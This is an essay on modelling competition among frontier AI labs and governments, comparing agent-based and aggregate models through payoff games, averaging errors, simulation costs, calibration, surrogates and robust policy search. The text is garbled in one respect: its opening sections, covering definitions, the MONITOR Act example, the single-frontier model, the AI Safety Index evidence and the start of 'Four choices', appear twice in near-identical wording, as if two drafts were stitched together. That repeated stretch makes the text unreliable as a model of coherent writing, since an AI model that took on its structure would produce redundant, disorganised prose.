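# Agent-based and aggregate models of AI developers and governments: what detailed actor modelling costs and when it pays

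## What it means to model labs and governments separately or together

A small number of companies, usually called labs, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments fund these labs, buy from them and regulate them. Researchers study the competition among labs and governments with models, which are simplified, explicit descriptions of who is competing, what each competitor can do, and how their separate choices combine into an outcome such as a safe product or a catastrophic accident. Nobody can run the real competition twice, so a model is one of the few ways to try out a policy before a government adopts it. Every modeller must decide whether to give each lab and each government its own goals and choices, or to treat a whole country, or the whole industry, as a single actor.

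An *actor* is a real lab, company or government whose behaviour someone wants to model. An *agent* represents one actor inside a model, with its own state (money, chips, position in the race) and its own way of choosing. (The AI industry also uses "agent" for software that acts on a user's behalf.) In an *agent-based model*, separate agents choose and interact in a simulation, and the modeller observes the overall result. An *aggregate model* merges actors into one decision-maker, or tracks only totals, averages or shares. *Resolution* is how finely a model separates actors, whether by country, by the labs within a country, or by the factions within a lab.

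A modeller might ask whether a rule that slows the leading lab would lower the risk of a disaster. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any developer releases an advanced model. This requirement would presumably constrain the leading lab first.

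An aggregate model might track a single AI frontier that advances at some speed, with safety research advancing beside it. A rule enters the model as a reduction in the frontier's speed, which gives safety research more time before dangerous systems arrive. This set-up more or less guarantees that the computed risk falls.

In an agent-based model, each lab has its own position and its own trade-off between speed and care, so the modeller can slow only the leading lab and see how the others react. Rivals may relax because the leader has stopped pulling away, or cut corners because first place has come within reach. A government may stop enforcing the rule once a foreign lab closes in. Risk can rise or fall, and the modeller has to run the simulation to find out which.

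Some evidence suggests that labs react to one another. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have voiced support for an option to slow or pause development, on the condition that several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stop at the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, in some cases citing what competitors do. Public statements are weak evidence of what a company would do under pressure, but these describe a choice that depends on other labs' choices, which a model with a single frontier cannot represent.

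### Four choices behind the label

A modeller makes at least four more or less independent choices, though people often talk about "agent-based" as if it were a single choice.

Modellers must choose which actors to include, and they usually choose labs and governments. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes existing models of AI development and regulation for neglecting the social context, including users, whose trust and willingness to adopt a product could speed up or slow down a risky race. The criticism seems fair for both imitative and novel products. If a scandal drives customers away, a reckless lab loses revenue, and a model without customers will leave out that loss.

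## What it means to model labs and governments separately or together

A few companies, usually called labs, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and governments fund, buy from and regulate them. Researchers study the competition among these labs and governments with models, which are simplified, explicit descriptions of who is competing, what each competitor can do, and how their separate choices combine into an outcome such as a safe product or a catastrophic accident. Nobody can run the real competition twice, so a model is one of the few ways to try out a policy before a government adopts it. Every modeller must choose whether to give each lab and government its own goals and choices or to treat a whole country, or the whole industry, as a single actor.

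An *actor* is a real lab, company or government whose behaviour someone wants to model. An *agent* represents one actor inside a model, with its own state (money, chips, position in the race) and its own way of choosing. (The AI industry also uses "agent" in a different sense, for software that acts on a user's behalf.) In an *agent-based model*, separate agents choose and interact in a simulation, and the modeller observes the overall result. An *aggregate model* merges actors into one decision-maker, or tracks only totals, averages or shares. *Resolution* is how finely a model separates actors, whether by country, by lab within a country, or by faction within a lab.

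Would a rule that slows the leading lab lower the risk of a disaster? *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US bills, current in December 2026, that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement would presumably first affect whichever lab is furthest ahead.

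An aggregate model might track a single advancing frontier, with safety research advancing beside it. With this set-up, the computed risk is almost certain to fall, because the rule slows the frontier and gives safety research more time before dangerous systems arrive.

In an agent-based model, each lab has its own position and its own trade-off between speed and care, so the modeller can test a rule that slows only the leading lab. Its rivals may relax because the leader is no longer pulling away, or they may cut corners because first place is within reach. A government may stop enforcing the rule once a foreign lab closes in. Risk can therefore rise or fall, and the modeller has to run the simulation to find out which.

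Some evidence suggests that labs react to one another. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly grading of AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have all voiced support for slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, in some cases citing what competitors do. Public statements are weak evidence of what a company would do under pressure, but these describe a choice that depends on other labs' choices, which a model with a single frontier cannot represent.

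### Four choices behind the label

Agent-based modelling involves at least four choices, which a modeller can make more or less independently, though people often talk about it as a single choice.

Modellers have to decide which actors to include, and they usually choose labs and governments. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models of AI development and regulation for neglecting the social context, including users, whose trust and adoption decisions might speed up or slow down a risky race. If a scandal drives customers away from a reckless lab, the lab loses business, and a model without customers omits that loss.

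It is also hard to decide what counts as a single actor. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), a dataset on the largest developers, separates Google DeepMind from its parent company because Google rents out much of its computing power or uses it elsewhere. By contrast, New York's RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI that takes effect in January 2027, counts a developer together with its affiliates in its revenue test, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Modelling each lab as one agent also assumes that disputes over who makes decisions inside the lab have already been settled. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives.

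The modeller must separately choose how an agent decides. The modeller can give it a *utility*, a number that ranks outcomes for that agent (game theorists also call it a payoff), and assume that the agent picks whatever ranks highest. The agent can instead follow a fixed rule, such as "match the fastest rival's spending", without having a goal. It can also learn, for instance by copying whichever agent did best last round. In some recent work, a language model or a human player reads a description of the situation and decides for the agent.

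Simple rules can produce surprising results. *Aggregation in agent-based models of economies* (Page 2012) describes a market in which half the traders hold ten apples each and the other half ten bananas. They meet in random pairs, one makes a random offer, and they trade if both prefer to. No trader looks for the best deal, yet on average apples trade for bananas one for one, which is the efficient price. Page calls a property emergent if the aggregate has it and no agent does. Similarly, an *emergent outcome* is an overall result that no agent chose and no single rule specifies. An example would be a race in which every lab ends up less careful than any of them wanted.

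Modellers must also decide who interacts with whom. The simplest assumption is that every lab reacts equally to every other, but real connections are uneven. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so a lab's supplier can also be a rival's parent company.

The last choice is how to get an answer from the model, which people often confuse with the other choices. Suppose two labs each choose to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each gets a utility of 3. If both are fast, each gets 1. If only one is fast, it gets 4 and the careful lab gets 0. Each lab gets more utility by going fast whatever the other does (4 instead of 3 if the other is careful, 1 instead of 0 if the other is fast), so both go fast. That pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by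 changing only its own choice.

This game has two agents with explicit utilities and is simple enough to solve by hand. It is not an agent-based model, because it involves no simulation. With more labs and more complicated utilities, algebra is no longer enough and a computer has to search for the equilibrium numerically, but the modeller still need not simulate the moves that lead to it.

Simulating how events unfold matters most when a game has several equilibria. Page compares such a game to an egg carton, where knowing the positions of the hollows does not tell you which one a dropped marble will settle in. In a social system, the equilibrium reached depends on how people learn. Page cites a game with three strategies in which two standard learning rules, started from the same point, almost never lead to the same equilibrium. A simulation can therefore give one answer where equilibrium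 analysis leaves several open, but the modeller has to trust the learning rule, and nobody has much basis for choosing one for AI labs.

A modeller can use equations without aggregating actors. Parunak, Savit and Riolo (1998), in *Agent-Based Modeling vs. Equation-Based Modeling*, built the same four-firm supply chain twice, once with agents and once with differential equations that kept separate inventories for the two firms in the middle. When customers ordered 220 units per period from firms that could process 100, both versions produced the same double rhythm in inventory. The equation version missed other effects, such as the way swings in orders grow as they pass down the chain. It missed them because the modellers had left out the flow of orders and could not credibly express the firms' planning procedure in that style of equation, not because the equations averaged anything. The modellers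 call the comparison preliminary, and their project was agent-based, which may have influenced it, but it does show that a model's mathematical form does not determine its resolution.

### Merging actors and averaging them

Modellers aggregate actors in two ways. They can merge several actors into one decision-maker, as when "the United States" stands in for its government and all its labs. Or they can average, replacing the actors with a total or a share, such as total computing power or the fraction of labs that cut safety, which may leave nobody in the model making choices.

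The trouble with merging shows up in the two-lab game. Replace the pair with one decision-maker who wants the largest combined utility, and it picks "careful" for both, since 3 + 3 beats 4 + 0 and 1 + 1. The race has gone, because one decision-maker has nobody to race against. In that model a rule requiring care looks pointless. In the two-player version, a rule that binds both labs takes each of them from 1 to 3. (Adding the utilities also assumes that a point is worth the same to both labs, which a mere ranking does not establish.)

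Sometimes a lab's factions have no sensible merged utility. Page uses a voting puzzle, the Condorcet triple, that also applies to factions within a lab. Suppose the commercial team would rather release a model now than test it for six months, and would rather test it than cancel it. The safety team ranks testing first, cancelling second and releasing now third. The legal team ranks cancelling first, releasing now (before a new liability law arrives) second and testing third. By majority vote, releasing now beats testing, testing beats cancelling, and cancelling beats releasing now. The lab therefore has no consistent ranking even though each faction does, so no single utility can reproduce its votes.

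Modelling labs and their government as a single actor works better when someone has the power to bind them all. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026, within days of the public release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national-security grounds. This makes it somewhat more plausible to model the United States as a single actor in decisions about release. It is much weaker evidence about how American labs treat one another while a model is still in training.

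Averaging has a cleaner test, which Page sets out as a diagram with two routes. Start from the states of all the agents, *x*. On one route, let the agents act (call this step *F*) and then add up the result (step *A*). On the other, add up first and then update the total by some rule *H* that uses only the total. The aggregate model is exact when both routes always end in the same place:

*H*(*A*(*x*)) = *A*(*F*(*x*))

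Differences between actors do not by themselves rule out an exact aggregate model. Suppose each lab spends a fixed sum on safety plus 5 percent of its revenue. Total safety spending then follows exactly from total revenue, however much the fixed sums and revenues differ between labs. Only the 5 percent rate must be the same for every lab. Page gives the same example with consumers and incomes.

A model that tracks only the total number of labs doing something can fail when labs respond to each other, even in a simple case. In Page's version of the Voter model, five agents sit in a ring, each doing 1 or 0, and an agent switches only when both of its neighbours are doing the opposite. Suppose the agents are labs and 1 means "publishes its safety tests". If two adjacent labs publish, each has a neighbour that agrees with it, so both continue forever. If the two publishers have one silent lab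 between them, both stop while the middle lab starts, and a round later it stops too. Both cases start with two publishers, so no rule based only on the count can predict both outcomes, which depend on where the publishers sit.

Parunak and colleagues cite an ecological study in which equations built on population averages predicted that predators and prey would cycle indefinitely, while a simulation of individuals mostly ended in extinction. The researchers considered the simulation more realistic, so the comparison measures how much the models disagree, not how far either is from nature. Still, anyone modelling catastrophic risk should worry when two models disagree about whether a population survives.

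### Three labs that skip safety

An invented example shows how large the error from averaging can be, even when the labs never interact. Suppose each of three labs skips a fraction *s* of the safety work it should do and causes a disaster with probability *s*², independently of the others. Squaring *s* makes small omissions nearly harmless but large ones dangerous.

If each of the three labs skips 0.3, each causes a disaster with probability 0.3² = 0.09, and the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.91³ = 0.246. If one lab skips 0.9 and the other two skip nothing, the average is still 0.3, but the chance of a disaster is 0.9² = 0.81. A modeller who knows only the average will report 0.246 in both cases, which is less than a third of the true figure in the second.

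The problem gets worse when the modeller asks about a policy. Suppose the reckless lab is also the leader, and a rule limits it to skipping 0.6. Its two rivals see an opportunity and start skipping 0.6 as well.

| Safety skipped by each lab | Average | True chance of a disaster | Chance computed from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| 0.9, 0, 0 (before the rule) | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.246 |
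| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 (after the rule) | 0.6 | 0.738 | 0.738 |

The true risk falls slightly, from 0.81 to 0.738. In the averaged model it triples. The modeller would advise against a rule that helps a little, and would be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. (Other invented numbers would flatter the averaged model more. The point is only that nothing prevents this.)

The error vanishes when the labs are identical, as the first and last rows show. It also vanishes for the expected number of disasters when the response is linear. If the probability of disaster were proportional to *s* instead of *s*², that number would depend only on the average. The chance of *at least one* disaster would still depend on how the skipping is divided among the labs, because disasters at two labs can overlap. With a probability of 0.1 × *s*, the difference is small, since three labs at 0.3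 give 0.087 and one lab at 0.9 gives 0.090. With a probability equal to *s*, the difference is much larger, at 0.657 and 0.9.

A modeller can also correct the aggregate model by adding the variance, which measures how far the labs spread around their average. This takes less work than modelling every lab. Under the squared rule, the expected number of disasters equals the number of labs times (average² + variance). For the reckless lab and its two careful rivals, that is 3 × (0.09 + 0.18) = 0.81, exactly the total from modelling each lab separately. One extra number is therefore sometimes enough, provided the modeller knows in advance which number matters and how a policy will change it.

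### How many labs there are

For most systems that people simulate, the argument for averaging is that there are too many parts to model separately. Parunak and colleagues put the number of shipping points in the US car industry at around 40,000, and doubt that any compact set of equations could avoid lumping them together. Lumping is also safer when there are many parts. If the parts vary independently and by similar amounts, the average of *n* of them varies about 1/√*n* as much as a single one does, which is half a percent as much for 40,000 sites.

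Frontier AI has far fewer than 40,000 parts. The Future of Life Institute assessed nine leading developers in July 2026: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. Its selection rule guarantees a place to at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, so the list is not purely a capability ranking. The institute also kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although its models had fallen out of the top ten by the time of selection.

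Other definitions give different counts. Epoch AI names five developers as having the most computing power in 2025 and 2026 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI), but its coverage so far is limited to the United States. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies covered by SB 53, California's law on frontier models, at roughly five to eight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve developers that have published policies for handling catastrophic risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, also covers twelve developers with published policies, including Cohere, Naver and G42, which are not among the nine. New York may soon provide a better list. According to the National Law Review, the state will require registration by 1 January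 2027 from developers operating there that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have revenue above $500 million.

Nine seems a reasonable working figure for the number of labs, though anything from five to twelve is defensible. Under the 1/√*n* rule, the average of nine labs still varies a third as much as a single lab does. The rule assumes that the labs' quirks are independent, which is not true of labs that watch each other closely. One unusual lab is also 11 percent of the population. The statistical case for averaging is therefore weak.

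With so few actors, modelling each one in detail takes little computing power. Nine agents form only 36 pairs, and a simulation with simple rules will run on a laptop, though the computation needed to solve a game among them exactly can grow much faster than the number of agents. Each added agent also brings more assumptions, which can reduce controllability, meaning how reliably the modeller can change one input, predict the effect and explain it. Page warns that agent-based models need a lot of data, as well as knowledge of how actors respond to what they know. For AI labs, modellers have about nine subjects, a few years of public behaviour and no completed race to learn from.

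## How cost and control change as actors are added

A modeller learns very little from running a simulation once, even if each run takes little compute. They also want to know what would have happened if a lab had chosen differently, if chance events had turned out differently, or if an assumption was wrong, and each of these questions multiplies the number of runs. A faster computer doesn't reduce other work, such as figuring out what each lab wants.

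### Combinations of choices

Suppose ten actors each choose one of five levels of safety spending. If every actor is different, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint choices, and an eleventh actor would multiply that by five. If the actors are interchangeable, all that matters is how many of them choose each level. For *n* actors and *k* options, the number of possible counts is

(*n* + *k* − 1)! / (*n*! × (*k* − 1)!)

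which comes to 1,001 for ten actors and five options.

| Actors (five options each) | Joint choices if all actors differ | Counts if actors are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 15 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 126 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 10,626 |

A modeller can treat labs and governments as two groups, with actors interchangeable only within each group. Eight identical labs and two identical governments then have 495 × 15 = 7,425 possible combinations of counts. Splitting the labs into five American and three Chinese ones raises the number to 66,150.

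A model whose agents follow fixed rules doesn't need all these combinations, because a run only includes the choices those rules lead to. The combinations matter when the modeller wants an equilibrium, which requires knowing what each actor would have got by choosing something else. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys a method for finding one. The analyst simulates each joint choice many times, averages what each player gets, and looks for equilibria in the resulting table. In the paper's demonstration, three bidders compete in a series of three auctions, and each bids 30, 50 or 70 percent of what the next item is worth to it. There are 27 joint choices, but the bidders are interchangeable, so only the number choosing each percentage matters, which leaves 10 distinct cases. Running 10,000 simulations of each case revealed a single equilibrium,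 in which everyone bids 30 percent. With ten actors who all differ and have five options each, running 10,000 simulations of every joint choice would take about 98 billion simulations.

Checking a suspected equilibrium takes far less work than filling in the whole payoff table. With ten actors, the modeller needs the payoffs at that joint choice and at every joint choice where just one actor switches to one of its four other options, which makes 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 joint choices. Finding a candidate usually takes more work, though Wellman and colleagues report that analysts can often do it without the whole table. A successful check does not rule out other equilibria.

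### Random events and uncertain inputs

Two runs with the same settings can end differently because a breakthrough comes early in one of them or an accident alarms the public in the other. Suppose about 20 percent of runs end in disaster. To estimate that share to within 2 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, the modeller needs about

1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.02² ≈ 1,540 runs

for every setting of the model. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number, to about 6,150. Rare disasters are worse: it takes about 9,500 runs to estimate a 1 percent risk to within 0.2 points.

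Comparing policies also takes many runs. If a rule lowers the risk from 20 to 18 percent, 1,540 runs with the rule and 1,540 without still leave a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points on the difference, so the modeller can't be confident that the rule had any effect. Using the same random events in both versions helps, because much of the noise then cancels out.

An aggregate model without random events needs only one run per setting. In *Agent-Based and Aggregate Modeling*, a set of lecture slides on health models, Osgood (2012) lists this as an advantage of aggregate models, along with run times that don't depend on population size. He argues that modellers who build and run a model faster have more time to understand it.

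Uncertain inputs multiply the number of runs again. The modeller doesn't know, for example, how fast research will progress, how quickly labs copy each other, or how strictly a government will enforce its rules. Ten such inputs at five levels each give 9,765,625 settings, which at 1,540 runs per setting is 15 billion runs. On one processor, these would take 174 days if each run lasted a thousandth of a second, and 477 years if each lasted a second. Modelling labs in more detail adds further inputs. Three inputs that all labs share become 27 if each of nine labs has its own values.

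So modellers sample the settings. The simplest way is to change one input at a time from a starting point, which takes only 41 settings for ten inputs at five levels. This misses effects that depend on a combination of inputs, such as a licensing rule that backfires only when rivals are close behind and enforcement is weak. Latin hypercube sampling is a better method. To get 200 settings, the modeller cuts each input's range into 200 slices, picks one value from each slice, and shuffles each input's list of values separately. The first setting takes the first value from every list, the second takes the second, and so on. The 200 settings cover each input's whole range evenly and vary all the inputs together. At 1,540 runs per setting, this takes 308,000 runs, or about five minutes at a thousandth of a second per run.

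With a sample like this, the modeller can do a sensitivity analysis. A common measure is the Sobol index, the share of the variation in the outcome that comes from a given input. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a study of Bolivia, used Sobol indices to compare policies and found that short-run victimisation responded most to measures that concentrate on crime hot spots. This finding applies only to that model's inputs and that outcome.

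Sampling avoids most of the computation, but a dangerous combination that occupies a tiny part of the range may fall between the 200 sampled points, which is a serious concern when studying catastrophes.

### What faster computers do not supply

A modeller with unlimited computing power would still have to specify what each actor wants. The two-lab game from the previous section shows how much can depend on this. Going fast was always the better choice in that game. But suppose being the only fast lab is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the lab's leaders worry more about accidents. Each lab then prefers to match its rival, being careful if the rival is careful (3 beats 2) and fast if the rival is fast (1 beats 0). The game now has two equilibria, and the labs could settle on the one where both are careful without anybody forcing them.

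Simulation cannot determine whether the right number is 4 or 2. The auctions that Wellman and colleagues describe don't have this problem, because a bidder's payoff is the value of what it wins minus what it pays. A lab presumably cares about money too, but also about prestige, safety, its national government and being first. Outsiders have to guess how much each of these matters to the lab, and people inside it may disagree.

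The usual remedy is calibration, in which the modeller adjusts the inputs until the model matches observed data. Calibrating a model of labs is hard because data are scarce. A more basic problem is that, as Osgood warns, individual-based models are typically not identifiable, meaning that more than one set of inputs fits the data. An observer who sees two labs racing, for example, cannot tell from that alone whether the payoff is 4 or 2.

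Following individuals over time can help distinguish cases that have the same totals. Osgood gives the example of a population in which the number of smokers stays constant. Some people may have quit for good while others never quit, or everyone may keep quitting and relapsing. The two cases have different health consequences and call for different policies, and only individual histories show which one is occurring. An agent-based model can use such histories, and with nine labs someone could compile them, though they would cover only a few years.

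Only some of this should count against detailed models, because an aggregate model of the frontier also needs a number for how much the frontier slows when a government regulates it. That number combines all the reactions that an agent-based modeller has to guess one by one. Osgood points out that people sometimes understand individual behaviour better than collective behaviour, and gives a company's response to competition as one example.

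An agent-based model also needs little storage for added detail. Suppose an aggregate model counts labs by three countries, three strategies and four levels of access to chips, which makes 36 categories. Adding a five-level measure of safety culture raises that to 180 categories for nine labs. The agent-based version needs only one more number for each lab, though it is difficult to know what that number should be.

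Understanding the result is the remaining cost, and I suspect modellers underestimate it most.

A single run follows only one of the paths the model could take. Gräbner, Bale and colleagues (2017) point out in *Getting the Best of Both Worlds* that even careful statistics over many runs do not give the certainty of a mathematical proof. If a modeller can switch ten mechanisms on or off, the model has 1,024 versions, and an odd result in the full version could come from any combination of the mechanisms.

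### When agents learn their own behaviour

A modeller who doesn't trust any particular rule can let the agents find one by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga, 2025) does this for households in a model economy, which learn how much to work and spend. Training took about 100,000 steps per household, so the total number of steps grew in proportion to the number of households. The largest model, with 529 households, took roughly two hours to train on one processor. To reduce computation, all the households shared one neural network, which received each household's productivity as an input so that they could still behave differently.

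The modeller must repeat the two-hour training whenever an input changes what the agents ought to learn. Five training runs for each of 200 sampled settings would take 2,000 hours, or 83 days. Nine labs should train faster than 529 households, unless their decisions are much harder to learn. Agents that consult a language model at every move usually need far more computing per run.

Training has to be repeated because it involves chance, and separate runs can settle on different outcomes. Suppose that in the two-lab game, being the only fast lab is worth 2. If the rival is careful with probability *p*, a careful lab gets 3*p* on average and a fast lab gets 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so being careful is better only if *p* is above one half. Two learning labs start by acting roughly at random. If the rival happens to be fast in six of the first ten rounds, the lab learns that being fast scores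 higher and does it more often, and the rival then learns the same. In another run, early luck may favour being careful, and both labs learn that instead. In either case neither lab gains by changing alone, so further training is unlikely to undo the result. Averaging the two runs would give an industry that is careful half the time, which happened in neither run.

Gabriele and colleagues did not report a split like this. With 20 identical households, their model came fairly close to a standard economic benchmark, although wealth was more evenly spread, with a Gini coefficient of 0.18 against 0.25 in the original (0 is perfect equality). But they note that no one has yet proved that independent learners converge on an equilibrium in this kind of setting.

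### Three tests of controllability

How far extra actors reduce controllability depends on the model, and a modeller can check by asking three questions.

To test whether a lever, such as a rule, moves the outcome the same way across runs, the modeller can run the simulation in pairs with the same random events, once with the rule and once without. Suppose that in 100 pairs the rule lowers the number of disasters from 20 to 15. It may have prevented five disasters and caused none, or prevented twelve and caused seven. The average effect is the same, but in the second case the rule is less reliable. The modeller should also repeat the test at other settings, because a lever that works when labs are far apart may fail when they are close.

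To find out why the seven extra disasters happen, the modeller can stop rivals from observing the leader's position. If the extra disasters disappear, the rivals' reactions are probably responsible. Modellers can sometimes explain how a model behaves without being able to predict its outcome. Gräbner and colleagues cite a 1989 model by the economist Brian Arthur, in which technologies compete for users. Researchers understand the model's behaviour very well, but nobody can predict which technology will dominate.

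One test of a model is whether a different set of inputs could give the same result. The model of the two racing labs fails this test, because payoffs of 4 and 2 both fit. The difference matters for policy because credible assurances that the other lab will be careful might be enough if the payoff is 2, but somebody has to enforce the agreement if it is 4. Aggregate models can fail in the same way. In a comparison of epidemic models, for instance, when an aggregate model was fitted to a population with a network, the values of its other inputs absorbed the network's effects.

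In a model with a single frontier, the modeller can halve the frontier's speed by changing one number, with predictable results. Governments can't simply set that speed and have to rely on licences, audits, export controls and a limited number of inspectors. An agent-based model can represent these tools directly and may show that they work unreliably. This makes the model look harder to control when the fault lies with the policy, but the unreliability could equally come from a badly chosen rule for the agents. To find out which, the modeller has to trace what caused the result, and then judge whether real labs would behave that way.

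### Grouping, approximating and pairing

Letting a few agents stand in for many similar ones can reduce the number of simulations a model needs. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2016) describes a simulated market with 25 ordinary traders, ten strategies and one market maker. Even with the traders treated as interchangeable, there are 52,451,256 combinations of strategies to simulate. Approximating the market with five traders cut that number to 7,150. The method tracks what happens when a single trader switches strategy, because that determines whether a combination is an equilibrium.

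Grouping actors suits a market in which no individual trader matters much. Among nine labs, grouping four or five laggards might be reasonable, but grouping the leader with any other lab would hide the leader's individual behaviour, which is probably what the modeller wants to study.

Modellers can also replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation, called a surrogate or emulator. They run the simulation at a few hundred sampled settings, then fit a statistical model or neural network to the results. Because the surrogate pools information from neighbouring settings, they may not need 1,540 runs at each one. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) reports that surrogates often reduce the computation required by several orders of magnitude.

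In the auction example, Wellman and colleagues added a fourth strategy, bidding 40 percent, and estimated its payoffs by averaging those for 30 and 50 percent instead of simulating it. Against two rivals bidding 30 percent, the estimated payoff was 47.85, while the simulated payoff was 50.48. Bidding 30 percent yields 51.5 in that situation, so switching to 40 percent is a mistake on either figure. But the approximation put the loss from switching at 3.65 when it was about 1, which made the equilibrium look more robust than it was. In a slightly different game, an error of that size would have hidden a profitable switch.

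Modellers can guard against this by going back to the simulator. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) uses a surrogate to search for good inputs with less computation, and the real simulation to expose settings that look good only because the surrogate is wrong. The paper reports that few agent-based modellers do this, and that they more often fit the surrogate once and then trust it. Readers should also check what a reported error measures. The Bolivian crime study ran its sensitivity analysis on an emulator and gives errors as small as 0.0003 to 0.0016, but those figures compare one emulator with another, not with the simulation.

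*Calibrating Agent-Based Models Using Uncertainty Quantification Methods* reports that ruling out implausible inputs before the main calibration roughly halved the number of runs needed for a model of territorial birds. This reduction is useful but small compared with the multiplications above.

A modeller can also build an equation version beside the agent version, which is what Gräbner and colleagues recommend. They start from a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson of why inequality often rises and then falls as a country develops. The rich hold power and accumulate wealth while the poor can't save enough to get started, so inequality grows. Eventually the poor would gain from a revolution, and the rich concede democracy to avoid one. Voters then choose redistribution, and inequality falls. The poor threaten to revolt when

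*h*ᵣ / *h*ₚ > λ(1 − μ) / (μ(1 − λ))

where *h*ᵣ and *h*ₚ are the assets of a rich and a poor person, λ is the share of people who are poor, and μ is the share of wealth that would survive a revolution. If 80 percent are poor and half the wealth would survive, the threat begins once a rich person owns more than four times as much as a poor one.

The agent version replaces fixed shares with individual people. With the right settings it reproduces the equation version's results, which is a good check for programming errors. The researchers then added unequal starting wealth and marriage between classes, both of which they can switch off. Averaged over 20 runs, inequality peaks later when people marry mostly within their own class. The equation helps explain why. When fewer people marry out of poverty, λ stays high, and so does the wealth gap needed to trigger a revolt. In the example, the threshold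 would drop from 4 to 1.5 if 60 percent of people were poor instead of 80.

The result is weak evidence about history. The researchers note that Britain, where inequality began to decline early, had less class-bound marriage than Germany, where the decline began late, but their marriage data come from the 1970s and 1980s. The method is more convincing as a way to keep control of a model, because the modeller knows what changed at each step. Gabriele and colleagues similarly reproduce a textbook model with one household before adding households that differ from each other. A modeller of the AI race could start with identical labs that all react to each other equally, check the simulation against a game solved by hand, and only then give the labs different resources and goals.

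The equation version can also speed up calibration, because modellers can fit it quickly and use the result as a starting point for the slower search through the agent version's inputs. Avegliano and Sichman (2023), in *Equation-Based Versus Agent-Based Models*, propose a multi-stage calibration method that uses both kinds of model. But building two versions adds work. Gräbner and colleagues found that some mechanisms have no exact counterpart in the other version, and that adding a feature often means making arbitrary choices about its details, which the modeller then has to test.

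### Searching for policies that hold up

The methods described so far reduce the work needed to get an answer from a given set of inputs. Decision-making under deep uncertainty is used when people cannot agree on the inputs or their probabilities. The modeller runs each policy through thousands of scenarios, finds where it does badly, and looks for policies that do acceptably in most of them.

Suppose a rule that slows only the leading lab leaves a 5 percent risk of disaster if rivals hold steady and a 30 percent risk if they cut corners. A rule that slows every lab leaves risks of 12 and 14 percent in the same two cases. Someone sure that rivals would hold steady would choose the first rule, but someone unsure might compare the rules by *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does than the best one available in the same scenario. The first rule has regrets of 0 and 16 points and the second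 has regrets of 7 and 0, so the second looks safer.

Advocates on the Effective Altruism Forum have argued for combining this approach with agent-based models in AI governance. They say that AI governance involves many actors who value different things and react to each other, and that nobody can put credible probabilities on the pace of progress or the number of secret projects. They also criticise highly aggregated economic models for assuming equilibrium and perfect foresight. They propose building an agent-based model, using an evolutionary algorithm to search for combinations of policies such as audits, licences and chip monitoring, and retesting the best combinations in tens of thousands of scenarios. This would produce a range of options with different trade-offs, since the best policy for safety may not be the best for fairness or economic growth.

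Computing time does not rule this out, at least for agents with simple rules. Suppose the search tests 10,000 policies in five bad scenarios and then retests the best 20 in 10,000 scenarios. That makes 250,000 settings, or 385 million runs at 1,540 runs each. At a thousandth of a second per run, one processor would finish in four and a half days. At one second per run, it would need 12 years, so the modeller would have to use a surrogate or many processors.

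The approach also makes calibration easier. The modeller can look for a policy that works whether being the only fast lab is worth 4 or 2, without having to decide which value is right. This seems to be the best argument for the approach, given how little anyone knows about what labs want.

But the choice of scenarios still matters. In the example, the rule on every lab has the lower average regret if half the scenarios have steady rivals (3.5 points against 8), but the rule on the leader has the lower average if nine in ten do (1.6 points against 6.3). A modeller who reports that a policy holds up in most scenarios is therefore relying on something much like a probability, even without stating one. Using the worst case instead avoids this, but the result then depends on the most extreme scenario. And if thousands of scenarios share the same mistaken rule for how labs react, they will all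 be wrong, so the modeller needs to vary the rules as well as the numbers.

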